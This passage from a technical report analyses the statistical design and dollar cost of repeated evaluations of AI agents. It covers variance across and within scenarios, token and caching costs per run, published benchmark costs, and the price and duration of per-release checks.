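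Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, reach the same conclusion. In their example with 400 runs, 100 tasks with 4 trials each have a 68% lower standard error than 10 tasks with 40 trials each. They assume that σ²between is five times σ²within, a higher ratio than they found on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning. There, differences between tasks made up 30% to 77% of the total variance. Even at 30%, the larger set of tasks has a standard error about 61% lower.

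New scenarios are not free, however. Someone has to write each one, build its environment and check that its rule for judging results is right. Minimizing the variance for a given total budget gives the best number of trials per scenario:

n = √((σ²within / σ²between) × (cost of a new scenario / cost of a run))

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies this to programming problems where σ²within was 0.28 times σ²between. Repeating runs was worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem were best when it cost about 88 runs. In the support agent's suite, σ²within is three times σ²between. If a scenario costs as much as 100 runs, the formula gives about 17 trials. But the company pays for the scenario once and can reuse it for every release. Over 100 releases, the scenario's cost per check falls to that of a single run, and the best number of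 trials falls to about two.

Even estimating these variances requires some repeated runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026), which plans tests for a set of 880 coding tasks, uses part of its budget for repeated runs because a single run can't show whether another run of the same task would give the same result.

More scenarios also help less when they are near-copies of each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, scored a model on sets of 100 math problems. The score's standard deviation across sets was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual estimate of this loss is the design effect, 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. At the ρ of 0.74 that Qiu measured, a company that wrote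 50 scenarios by rephrasing each of five customer complaints ten ways would have the equivalent of six or seven independent ones.

Testing on related scenarios loses less information when they are only loosely related. Qiu also looked at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. Forty tasks from two projects provided as much information as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

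### When the same scenarios run again

A regression test runs the baseline and the candidate on the same scenarios, so a hard scenario lowers both scores. If the team only wants to know whether the agent has gotten worse on this suite, the first term of the variance no longer applies. That leaves σ²within / (m × n) for each version, and repeating a scenario reduces it just as well as adding a similar one.

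If the team wants to draw conclusions about requests outside the suite, part of the first term applies again. It depends on how much the *change* in pass rate varies from scenario to scenario, which is usually less than the pass rates themselves vary. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The example uses 1/9 for the variance of the differences, but the correct value is 1/12, which gives 12.9 and 6.8 points. Asking ten times as many questions once each would lower the figure to about 4 points with the same number of runs.

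Repeating runs reduces error more when the two versions are very similar. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) used SWE-bench Verified to compare two series of training checkpoints that started from the same model. The error from the choice of tasks was about one-sixth of the error from run-to-run variation. At that ratio, averaging 36 runs of each task cuts the total error to about a quarter of its single-run level.

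Most release candidates resemble their baseline, so Wang's result is encouraging for teams with small suites. But it depends on the change affecting all tasks in much the same way. An edit to the refund instructions may leave most scenarios alone and break a few, and the outcome then depends heavily on whether the suite includes those few. Wang also warns against measuring only run-to-run variation when the goal is to learn how the agent performs beyond the test set. Rerunning the same 50 scenarios can show very precisely that the agent still handles them, while customers run into failures that no scenario covers.

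### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary when the tasks stay the same. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs.

The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness, for example, solved 23.9% of tasks on average, but single passes ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. The median standard deviation between passes was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two single passes of the same agent would differ by 3 points or more about 16% of the time. A 3-point difference is as large as many of the improvements that developers report.

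The standard deviation would be even higher if all tasks were equally hard. If Qwen3-32B had a 23.9% chance of passing each task, its score would have a standard deviation of 1.9 points between runs, compared with the 1.4 that the researchers observed. The observed figure is lower because many tasks nearly always fail or nearly always pass, so they add little variation. Differences between tasks account for roughly half of the total variance here, and that half disappears when the agent attempts the same tasks again.

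The researchers then calculated how many passes each agent needs for a comparison with 80% power and a two-sided α of 5%. The last column gives the passes needed at the median standard deviation, converted into runs.

| Difference to detect | Passes at the lowest standard deviation (0.7 points) | Passes at the median (1.5 points) | Passes at the highest (1.8 points) | Runs per agent at the median |
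|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 | 18,000 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 | 4,500 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 |

Comparing two agents with nine passes each takes 9,000 runs, and this only tests whether their averages differ. Large suites suit coarse checks because one pass of each agent is enough to detect a 10-point change in the average.

A team that plans its own test this way needs a good estimate of its run-to-run variation, and the spread of a few overall scores gives a poor one. When Wang simulated 100 questions with five runs each, the estimate based on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the one based on the results for each question. Five trials per scenario can therefore be enough to plan a suite-level test if the team keeps the individual results.

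### A few scenarios cause most of the variation

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) shows where the variation comes from in a suite built for regular product testing. The researchers' company, Explyt, makes a coding assistant and tests it every night on tasks drawn from programmers' daily work. The suite has 16 scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, for 32 test points. To measure the variation, the researchers ran an agent based on GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, five times on each point and checked the results with automated tests and similar rules.

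| Passes in five runs | Test points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Half of the test points (16) gave mixed results, and they account for all of the measured run-to-run variation. Based on these counts, the pass rate from a single pass over the suite has a standard error of about 6.3 percentage points. With one pass per version, the pass rate would have to drop by about 26 percentage points for the comparison to detect the drop 90% of the time. The suite's overall quality index varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, because it averages the pass rate with five scores from a language model that reviews each run.

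Bjarnason and colleagues' data have a similar pattern. One of their agents, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so about 37% of tasks gave mixed results. With Devstral 2, a stronger model in a different harness, about 27% of tasks did.

Running every scenario the same number of times is therefore wasteful if the goal is a precise average. In the AgentLens suite, running all 32 test points five times each gives a standard error of 2.8 points. Moving all 160 runs to the 16 unstable test points, ten for each, would apparently lower it to 2.0. The average must then weight every test point equally, because pooling the runs would count the unstable ones too often.

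Dropping the steady scenarios altogether would be a mistake, however. A scenario with an 80% pass rate passes five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the 15 perfect records are probably due to luck. The candidate can also break a steady scenario, and the gate would not detect this if it no longer ran that scenario. Neyman allocation, a standard rule from survey statistics, sets the number of trials for each scenario in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is its pass rate. Scenarios with pass rates of 50%, 90% and 99% would get trials in a ratio of about 5 to 3 to 1.

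Unstable scenarios also need more trials when each scenario gets its own verdict. Before paying for those trials, a team should find out why a scenario is unstable. The instructions may be ambiguous, or the rule for judging results may reject some correct answers. If the agent is unreliable, fixing it helps customers and makes every later test of that scenario cheaper.

Besides precision, the harm a failure could cause is a reason to give a scenario more trials. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) proposes allocating trials according to both possible harm and the results so far, with attention to payments, irreversible actions and company policy. By that standard, the support agent's refund-limit scenario should get far more trials than a routine order lookup, even if both have passed every time.

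## What does one run of an agent cost?

One run of an agent can cost less than a cent or more than ten dollars. The price depends mainly on how many steps the agent takes, which model it uses and whether the provider stores the agent's history between steps.

### Why one run uses so many tokens

A language model retains no information between calls, so the harness resends the whole history at every step of a task, including the instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's message and every earlier action and tool result. Providers charge for all the tokens the model receives (input) and writes (output), so the team pays for the same text many times.

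Suppose the starting prompt has B tokens and each step adds a tokens, made up of the model's own text and the tool's reply. The input at step k is then B + (k − 1) × a, and the total over K steps is:

total input = K × B + a × K(K − 1)/2

A coding agent might start with a 10,000-token prompt, add 2,000 tokens per step and finish in 40 steps. Over the whole run, the model receives 400,000 input tokens from the starting prompt and 1,560,000 from the tokens added later, or 1.96 million in total. The prompt at the last step is only 88,000 tokens long, so the model receives each token about 22 times on average.

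The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so long runs are disproportionately expensive. If the same agent took 80 steps, it would use 7.12 million input tokens, 3.6 times as many. If the support agent starts with 5,000 tokens, adds 500 per step and finishes in eight steps, it uses only 54,000.

Even a short task can start with a long prompt, because the prompt includes the tool descriptions. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, giving a model the company's standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to a request.

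### What caching saves

Nearly all of those 1.96 million tokens are text the model has already processed. With *prompt caching*, the provider keeps the results of that processing. It usually charges a little more than the normal input price to write new text to the cache, and far less to read it at later steps. In the 40-step run, the harness writes 88,000 tokens to the cache once and reads the other 1.872 million from it.

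The table shows the cost of this run at list prices from late November 2026, assuming the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step. The prices per million tokens come from Anthropic, from OpenAI's *Flagship models* for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Those for GPT-6.2 Astra come from TrustList, a software directory (*GPT-6.2 Astra*).

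| Model | Input | Output | Cache write | Cache read | 40-step run without caching | 40-step run with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $10 | $0.20 | $16.48 | $2.05 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $10 | $0.40 | $16.48 | $2.43 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 | $3 | $0.15 | $6.18 | $0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $4.12 | $0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.21 | $0.04 |

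Caching cuts the cost of the run on Fable 5.2 to an eighth. The same 40 steps on Haiku 5.5 cost about a fiftieth of that reduced amount, although a small model may need more steps or fail more often. The support agent's eight steps, with 150 tokens of output each, cost about 14 cents on Fable 5.2 and 0.2 cents on Haiku 5.5.

Caching also reduces the extra cost of long runs. With caching, the 80-step run on Fable 5.2 costs $4.67. That is 2.3 times the price of the 40-step run, down from 3.6 times without caching, because most of the extra input is cheap cache reads.

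These savings depend on the steps following each other quickly, since Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes. If a slow tool delays the last step beyond that, the harness has to write 86,000 tokens to the cache again, which adds $0.84 to the $2.05. A team can use a one-hour cache instead, but this adds $0.53 to every run.

Haiku 5.5 also gets more expensive on long tasks, because all its prices are five times as high once a prompt is longer than 100,000 tokens. If the coding agent took 60 steps on Haiku 5.5, the last 14 would cost more than twice as much as the first 46.

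### Input or output?

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a coding question that a model answers in one go. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest cost in every phase, from exploring the code to checking the fix.

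In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) got a different result with a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, which he ran 2,700 times on five tasks from the same benchmark. Output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. Cached input accounted for about 35% of the cost and new input for 13%.

The two results are compatible because the cost split depends on the model's prices. An output token costs 50 times as much as a cache read on Sonnet 4.5, and 200 times as much on Fable 5.2. In the 40-step run on Fable 5.2, output makes up 39% of the cost, cache writes 43% and cache reads 18%. As cache reads get cheaper, teams save less by shortening the prompt and more by reducing steps, since every step adds output and cache writes. Smékal recommends reducing steps for the same reason.

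### Why the same task costs more on some runs

Bai and colleagues compared each model's four runs on the same task. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the most extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

Smékal ran each setup 15 times and found a typical spread of ×1.34, so about two-thirds of runs cost between 75% and 134% of the usual amount. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. The two studies therefore agree well on ordinary variation.

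In Bai and colleagues' data, success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run of a task to the next cheapest and then leveled off. The more expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file, which suggests that the agent was repeating steps without making progress.

Failed runs also tend to cost more than successful ones. All eight models solved 230 of the tasks and all eight failed another 100. They generally used more tokens on the 100 they all failed. The gap was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi K2. A release candidate that has gotten worse may therefore cost more to test than the baseline did.

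The wording of the task also affects the cost. Smékal wrote each of the five tasks in 12 ways, ranging from an error log to a full specification with requirements and examples. One version gave the agent the solution, and he left it out of the comparisons. Replacing the full specification with a short description of what the user needs raised the cost by 29.7% on average, with a 90% credible interval of 5% to 59%. The increase was between 13% and 24% for four of the tasks and 115% for the fifth. The success rate did not measurably change.

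Concrete examples of the expected behavior seemed to help most. Without them, the agent took 7% more turns, while removing any one of five other sections made no clear difference. An engineer's carefully written scenario may therefore cost less to run than a real customer's vague complaint. A team that rewrites its scenarios to sound more like customers should measure the cost again.

The model's reasoning-effort setting made a much larger difference. A typical run cost $0.117 at low effort and $0.561 at maximum effort, nearly five times as much. If a team tests at low effort to save money but ships at a higher setting, it is testing a different agent from the one it ships.

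### What researchers have paid per run

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public accounting of agent tests. The project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 per run, at September 2025 token prices. The average covers nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. It combines models with very different prices, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 per million input tokens, and Claude Opus 4.1, at $15.

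Newer figures come from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that records what it costs to run different models in the same harness. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, a paper about stopping test runs early, reproduce its totals for June 2026. Dividing each total by the number of tasks gives the cost per run:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
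| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 500 | $1.43 | $1.52 | $1.87 |
| SWT-bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 500 | $1.47 | $0.92 | $1.62 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (fixing bugs described partly in images) | 517 | $4.39 | $2.81 | $1.24 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $7.91 | $0.74 | $1.80 |
| Commit0 (writing a software library from scratch) | 54 | $12.48 | $5.56 | $1.19 |

Most of these runs cost between $1 and $3, and only three of the 15 figures reach the $5 to $15 that AgentAssay assumes. No model is the cheapest on every benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive of the three models on SWE-bench Verified but cost less than a tenth as much as Claude 5 on Commit0, so a team can't work out the cost of its own agent from a price list or someone else's benchmark.

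The range is much wider when the harness and settings vary as well. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists the cheapest and most expensive pass over each benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard as of April 2026. The table shows some of these totals converted to costs per run.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cheapest setup, per run | Most expensive setup, per run |
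|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | $0.002 | $0.75 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $0.006 | $3.60 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $0.02 | $5.37 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | $0.04 | $11.33 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $0.05 | $17.15 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing bugs) | 50 | $0.08 | $32.00 |

TAU-bench Airline is the closest match to the support agent, because its agents look up and change bookings for simulated customers. The 14 cents calculated above for Fable 5.2 is well within the TAU-bench Airline range. The high end of the table probably overstates what a careful team would pay, since the most expensive GAIA figure doesn't include savings from caching.

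More expensive agents often perform little better than cheaper ones. On the Online Mind2Web benchmark, one harness with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $5.26 per run and completed 40% of the tasks, while another with GPT-5 cost $0.57 and completed 42%.

### Judges, simulated users and sandboxes

Checking a simple rule, such as that the database shows a refund of no more than $100, costs almost nothing. But software can't easily check whether the agent was polite or explained the refund correctly, so many teams have another language model read the trace and grade it. If that model reads all 90,000 tokens of the 40-step run and writes 1,000, grading adds about $0.76 on Fable 5.2, more than a third of the cost of the run itself, or about one cent on Haiku 5.5.

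Grading can cost more than running the agent when there is a lot to grade. PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, has 8,316 grading criteria. Hugging Face estimates that one attempt at one paper costs about $400 with o1, an older OpenAI model. Grading that attempt costs $66 with the smaller o3-mini as the judge, or about $830 with o1.

Testing conversations requires a simulated user, a second model that plays the customer. Like the agent, it receives its instructions and the conversation so far at every turn, but its history is shorter because it doesn't include the agent's tool results. Suppose it starts with 1,000 tokens of instructions, each exchange adds 300, and it writes five messages of 80 tokens. Without caching, it costs 8 cents on Fable 5.2, more than half as much as the support agent, and 0.1 cents on Haiku 5.5. The simulated user's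 wording also varies from run to run, which can make the pass rate less stable.

The agent also needs a computing environment to run in. OpenAI charges $0.03 for 20 minutes in a container (an isolated environment) with 1 GB of memory and $1.92 for one with 64 GB. It bills for at least five minutes, so even a very short run in the 1 GB container costs $0.0075. That is negligible compared with the token cost of a coding agent on a frontier model. For the support agent on GPT-6 Luna, whose token prices match those of Haiku 5.5 for short prompts, the container would cost more than three times as much as the tokens.

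Web search fees can also exceed the cost of tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 searches, so 20 searches add $0.20 to a run. The tokens for the 40-step run on Haiku 5.5 cost $0.04.

Some tasks need expensive hardware. In MLE-bench, agents enter machine-learning competitions and get 24 hours on a graphics processor for each attempt. Hugging Face estimates that each attempt costs about $73, including about $36 for the processor.

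Teams also pay for runs they can't use. If one run in ten crashes near the end because of a fault in the environment and the team repeats it, the cost of each valid run rises by about 11%. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for their runs of one customer-service agent when they discovered that its harness had leaked benchmark data to it, and they had to discard all of its results.

### Why a test budget is hard to predict

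The cost equation from the first section uses the average cost of a run, which a small pilot can underestimate if a few runs cost far more than the rest. Suppose 99% of an agent's runs cost $1 and 1% cost $30. The true average is $1.29, but a pilot of 20 runs has an 82% chance of including no expensive run, in which case the team will budget $1 per run.

With these numbers, one pass over 50 scenarios costs $50 about 61% of the time, $79 about 31% of the time and at least $108 the remaining 9%. The cost of a larger check varies less relative to its average. A check with 1,000 runs costs $1,290 on average and has about a 5% chance of costing more than $1,440.

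The ordinary spread of ×1.34 that Smékal measured is much less of a problem, because at that spread the average of 20 runs of one scenario has a standard error of about 7%. Differences between scenarios are harder to handle. The typical run cost $0.11 on the cheapest of Smékal's five tasks and $1.16 on the most expensive, so an estimate from a pilot that covers only a few scenarios can be far off.

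SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a programmer would need for each task, but Bai and colleagues found only a modest correlation between these estimates and agents' token use (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.32). On about 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than on the average task expected to take over an hour.

Asking the agent for an estimate doesn't work well either. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the code and predict how many tokens it would need. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and all eight models underestimated their use. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task.

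A team can predict costs more accurately if it runs each scenario at least once. Smékal's method uses other tasks to estimate how much the description and effort setting change the cost, then uses test runs of a new task to estimate its overall cost level. One test run, which cost $0.11, reduced the typical prediction error from 161% to 36%, and ten reduced it to 25%. With one test run, a team would still have to budget 1.9 times the predicted cost to cover 90% of cases.

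A limit on each run would prevent the most extreme bills, but it can change the result. Smékal first limited each run to 60 turns, which cut off 112 of them. When he repeated those runs with a limit of 120 turns, 108 finished. The lower limit had mostly affected runs with shorter task descriptions, because agents needed more turns for them. A test should therefore use the same limit as the product, or it will count slow successes as failures.

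### Cheaper tokens, longer tasks

Token prices for the leading models have fallen. The 40-step run with caching would cost $5.96 on Claude Opus 4.1, nearly three times as much as on Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Fable 5.2 costs 20% less for both, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 for input and $20 for output, and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, at half those prices.

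The price of cached input has fallen even faster in some cases. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the input price fell by 20% but the cached input price fell by 60%. These changes cut the cost of the 40-step run from $3.97 to $2.43.

Actual savings can be smaller than list prices suggest, though. According to Anthropic, the tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 and later models may divide the same text into up to 35% more tokens. At worst, that would raise the cost of the Fable 5.2 run from $2.05 to $2.77. Some low prices are also temporary. Google doubled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon on December 1, 2026, when a promotion ended, and will do the same with Gemini 3.8 Flash on January 1, 2027. A test budget set in November could therefore cover only half as many runs.

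Newer models may need fewer tokens for a given task. On a set of coding tasks run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, GPT-6 Astra cost about the same per task as GPT-5.6 Sol and less than half as much as Claude Fable 5 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Since Astra's listed token prices are 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol, it seems to have used far fewer tokens, although GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional price may account for part of the gap. The result fits OpenAI's statement that it trained Astra to complete tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also reports that its latest models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

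However, companies are also giving agents longer tasks. In SaaS-Bench, the benchmark of office work, Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 175 steps per task. If the coding agent in the example above took 175 steps, it would use 32 million input tokens, and a run on Fable 5.2 would cost $13.45 even with caching. A run of only about 97 steps on Fable 5.2 would cost as much as the 40-step run on Opus 4.1. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can work on engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents. A realistic test of such work would cost far more than any run in the tables above.

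The measured costs don't show a clear fall either. Kapoor and colleagues' 2025 average of $1.84 is within the range of $1.43 to $1.87 for SWE-bench Verified in June 2026, though the comparison is rough because their average includes several cheap models and many other kinds of tasks. An unchanged scenario, such as the support agent's refund request, should still get cheaper to run as prices fall, but the cost of running a whole suite may not fall if the suite grows with the agent's tasks.

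## What does a full check cost for each release, and when is that too much?

A full check of one release can cost less than a dollar or more than $100,000, depending mostly on the price of a single run. AgentAssay's estimate of $25,000 to $75,000, for 5,000 runs at $5 to $15 each, is near the top of that range. The estimate includes too few trials to compare two measured versions, but its price per run is higher than most agents cost.

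### The price behind the estimate

Bhardwaj gives no source for the $5 to $15. One passage describes it as the price of a complex run on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but a worked example in the same paper prices a customer-support agent on GPT-4o at $0.15 per run. The paper contains several other prices as well, and the cost of the same 5,000 runs depends on which one is used:

| Price per run | Where it appears in AgentAssay | Cost of 5,000 runs |
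|---|---|---|
| $5 to $15 | Estimate for a complex agent on a frontier model | $25,000 to $75,000 |
| $0.01 to $1.00 | Discussion of tests that stop early | $50 to $5,000 |
| $0.15 | Worked example of a support agent | $750 |
| About $0.03 | Total bill of $227 divided by 7,605 trials | About $150 |
| At most $0.0033 | Average for the most expensive model in the main experiment | $16.50 |

Trials in the main experiment averaged only 106 to 561 tokens, depending on the model, while even the eight-step support agent described earlier receives 54,000 input tokens. The experiment therefore can't show what it costs to test a complex agent.

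Most measured costs for longer tasks are below $5, as in the OpenHands Index. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a paper on choosing which tests to run, puts the cost of running a random fifth of SWE-bench Verified at $45, or about 45 cents per run.

Costs for harder tasks do reach Bhardwaj's range. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 working web applications, each with a hidden bug, and asked them to find and fix problems in one area of the product. The average cost per task ranged from $0.15 with GPT-5.6 Luna to $25.01 with Claude Opus 5. The median across the 15 agents was $2.53, and five averaged more than $5. *AgentTime* (2026) tested whether agents can work for a requested length of time. At maximum reasoning effort, 666 runs with each model cost about $9,000 for Claude Fable 5.1 (about $13.50 per run) and about $12,000 for OpenAI's Astra (about $18 per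 run).

At the prices in the previous section, $5 to $15 pays for about 85 to 190 steps of the example coding agent on Claude Fable 5.2. That many steps is realistic for the long office tasks in SaaS-Bench, but far too many for an agent that looks up an order and issues a refund.

Judging the results can add a lot to the cost of testing a cheap agent. Yao and colleagues have a second agent operate each repaired application in a browser to check whether the bug is gone. The cheapest judging setup costs $0.16 per task, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Luna costs to make the repair. Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge costs $3.84 per task, so judging 5,000 runs would cost $19,200, compared with $800 for the cheapest setup.

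Bhardwaj also says that one check costs more than many teams spend on production use in a month. Whether this is true depends on traffic and hardly at all on the price of a run. If a test run costs about as much as a customer's request, 5,000 test runs cost more than a month of production only when customers send fewer than 5,000 requests a month. The check costs as much as five days of operation for an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day, and as much as 72 minutes of operation for one that handles 100,000.

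### The bill for three agents

The table below recalculates the bill for agents at three prices:

- The $0.003 agent does a short task on a cheap model. The support agent on Claude Haiku 5.5 costs slightly less.
- The $1.50 agent fixes ordinary software bugs on a leading model.
- The $12 agent does long, open-ended work, like Claude Fable 5.1 in SWEeper-Bench, which averaged $11.76.

For each agent, the table compares AgentAssay's 5,000 runs with two tests that have 90% power to detect a fall in pass rate from 90% to 80% against a measured baseline. The first test uses 215 trials of each of the 50 scenarios to detect a fall in each one. The second uses 215 trials in total to detect a fall in the suite's average. The monthly figures assume four weekly releases or 21 working days.

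| Cost per run | What the check covers | Runs | One check | Weekly releases, per month | Daily releases, per month | Ten releases a day, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.003 | AgentAssay's 100 trials per scenario | 5,000 | $15 | $60 | $315 | $3,150 |
| $0.003 | Each scenario | 10,750 | $32 | $129 | $677 | $6,773 |
| $0.003 | Suite average | 215 | $0.65 | $2.58 | $14 | $135 |
| $1.50 | AgentAssay's 100 trials per scenario | 5,000 | $7,500 | $30,000 | $157,500 | $1.6 million |
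| $1.50 | Each scenario | 10,750 | $16,125 | $64,500 | $338,625 | $3.4 million |
| $1.50 | Suite average | 215 | $323 | $1,290 | $6,773 | $67,725 |
| $12 | AgentAssay's 100 trials per scenario | 5,000 | $60,000 | $240,000 | $1.3 million | $12.6 million |
| $12 | Each scenario | 10,750 | $129,000 | $516,000 | $2.7 million | $27.1 million |
| $12 | Suite average | 215 | $2,580 | $10,320 | $54,180 | $541,800 |

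These amounts cover only new runs of the candidate. Rerunning the baseline alongside it doubles the cost of the tests that compare the candidate with a measured baseline. The amounts for checking each scenario also leave out the correction for running 50 tests at once. With that correction, the check takes 23,900 runs, which cost $72, $35,850 and $286,800 for the three agents, respectively.

The cost of a check depends more on the price of a run than on the guarantee. The most expensive agent costs 4,000 times as much per run as the cheapest, while checking each scenario takes 50 times as many runs as checking the average. A team with the $0.003 agent can afford any of these checks, even ten times a day, but a team with the $12 agent would pay more than $10,000 a month to check only the average once a week.

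In a worked example, CircleCI's *The 2025 State of Software Delivery* (2025) values a developer's time at $1.50 per minute, or about $15,000 for a month of eight-hour days. At that rate, checking the $1.50 agent's average every day costs less than half as much as one developer, while checking each scenario every day costs as much as 22 developers.

### What ordinary testing costs

The computing for a conventional test run costs very little. GitHub's *Actions runner pricing* lists a standard two-core Linux machine at $0.006 per minute, so a ten-minute test job costs 6 cents. The $323 check of the suite's average costs as much as about 5,400 such jobs. A large project may run many jobs in parallel on bigger machines, but a hundred of these ten-minute jobs on the standard machine would cost only $6.

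Some parts of an agent can be tested quickly because they don't use a language model. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food and drink orders, with ordinary code for recalculating prices, rejecting unsuitable requests and determining when to escalate. The 225 tests of this code run on every change and finish in a total of 2.39 seconds. A single live conversation with the agent takes a median of 73 seconds, so live tests run only nightly or for releases. The fast tests can show that the code still works, but not that the model will call it at the right moment.

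How often teams would need a check depends on how often they ship. According to CircleCI (2026), which runs release pipelines for other companies, the median team ran about 1.7 workflows a day on its main branch in the second quarter of 2026, and the top 5% ran 15.6. At those rates, checking the average of the $1.50 agent every time would cost about $11,500 a month for the median team and $106,000 for the top 5%. Ten-minute test jobs would cost them about $2 and $20 a month.

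These figures probably overstate the number of agent releases. CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) treats workflows on the main branch as a sign of code headed for production, but Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that a pipeline run is not a deployment. Many changes also have nothing to do with the agent.

Even cheap checks add up at the busiest companies. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports that each of its ten most active teams validates more than 10,000 changes a day. If every change triggered a $0.65 check, each team would pay more than $6,500 a day.

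### How long 5,000 runs take

A check that a team can afford may still take too long. In CircleCI's worked example, a company wants to cut its average workflow from 20 minutes to 10. Few of the published agents could finish 5,000 runs in 10 minutes.

The table shows how long four agents would need, assuming that 32 parallel workers all stay busy until the end. The figure of 32 comes from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), which used up to that many workers. The infotainment agent is from *ARIA* (2026), where agents test the screens and menus of infotainment systems.

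| Agent | Time per run | 5,000 runs, one at a time | 5,000 runs, 32 at a time | 215 runs, 32 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-ordering agent | 73 seconds (median) | 101 hours | 3.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| Browser agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 minutes (mean) | 333 hours | 10.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| Infotainment test agent, first pass | 8.4 minutes (mean) | 700 hours | 22 hours | 56 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in SWEeper-Bench | 28 minutes (mean) | 2,350 hours | 73 hours | 3.2 hours |

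Only the food-ordering agent could finish 215 runs in ten minutes this way. To finish 5,000 runs of the browser agent in ten minutes, a team would have to run at least 2,000 at once.

Adding workers stops shortening the check once every run has its own, because the check can't end before the slowest run does. One in ten of the browser agent's runs took longer than 8.6 minutes. The infotainment agent's first pass took between 1.5 and 48.7 minutes, and *ARIA* describes the system as suited to nightly regression runs rather than immediate feedback. In SWEeper-Bench, Qwen 3.8 Flash worked on three tasks for nearly the full eight-hour limit without producing a fix. If a release has to wait for every run, one run like these could delay it by a whole working day.

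A cheaper agent can take longer to test. In SWEeper-Bench, Qwen 3.8 Flash cost $0.76 per task and took 102 minutes on average, while Grok 4.6 cost $6.41 and took 12 minutes. At those rates, 5,000 runs would cost $3,800 with Qwen and $32,050 with Grok. With 500 runs in parallel, the full set would take at least 17 hours with Qwen and about two hours with Grok.

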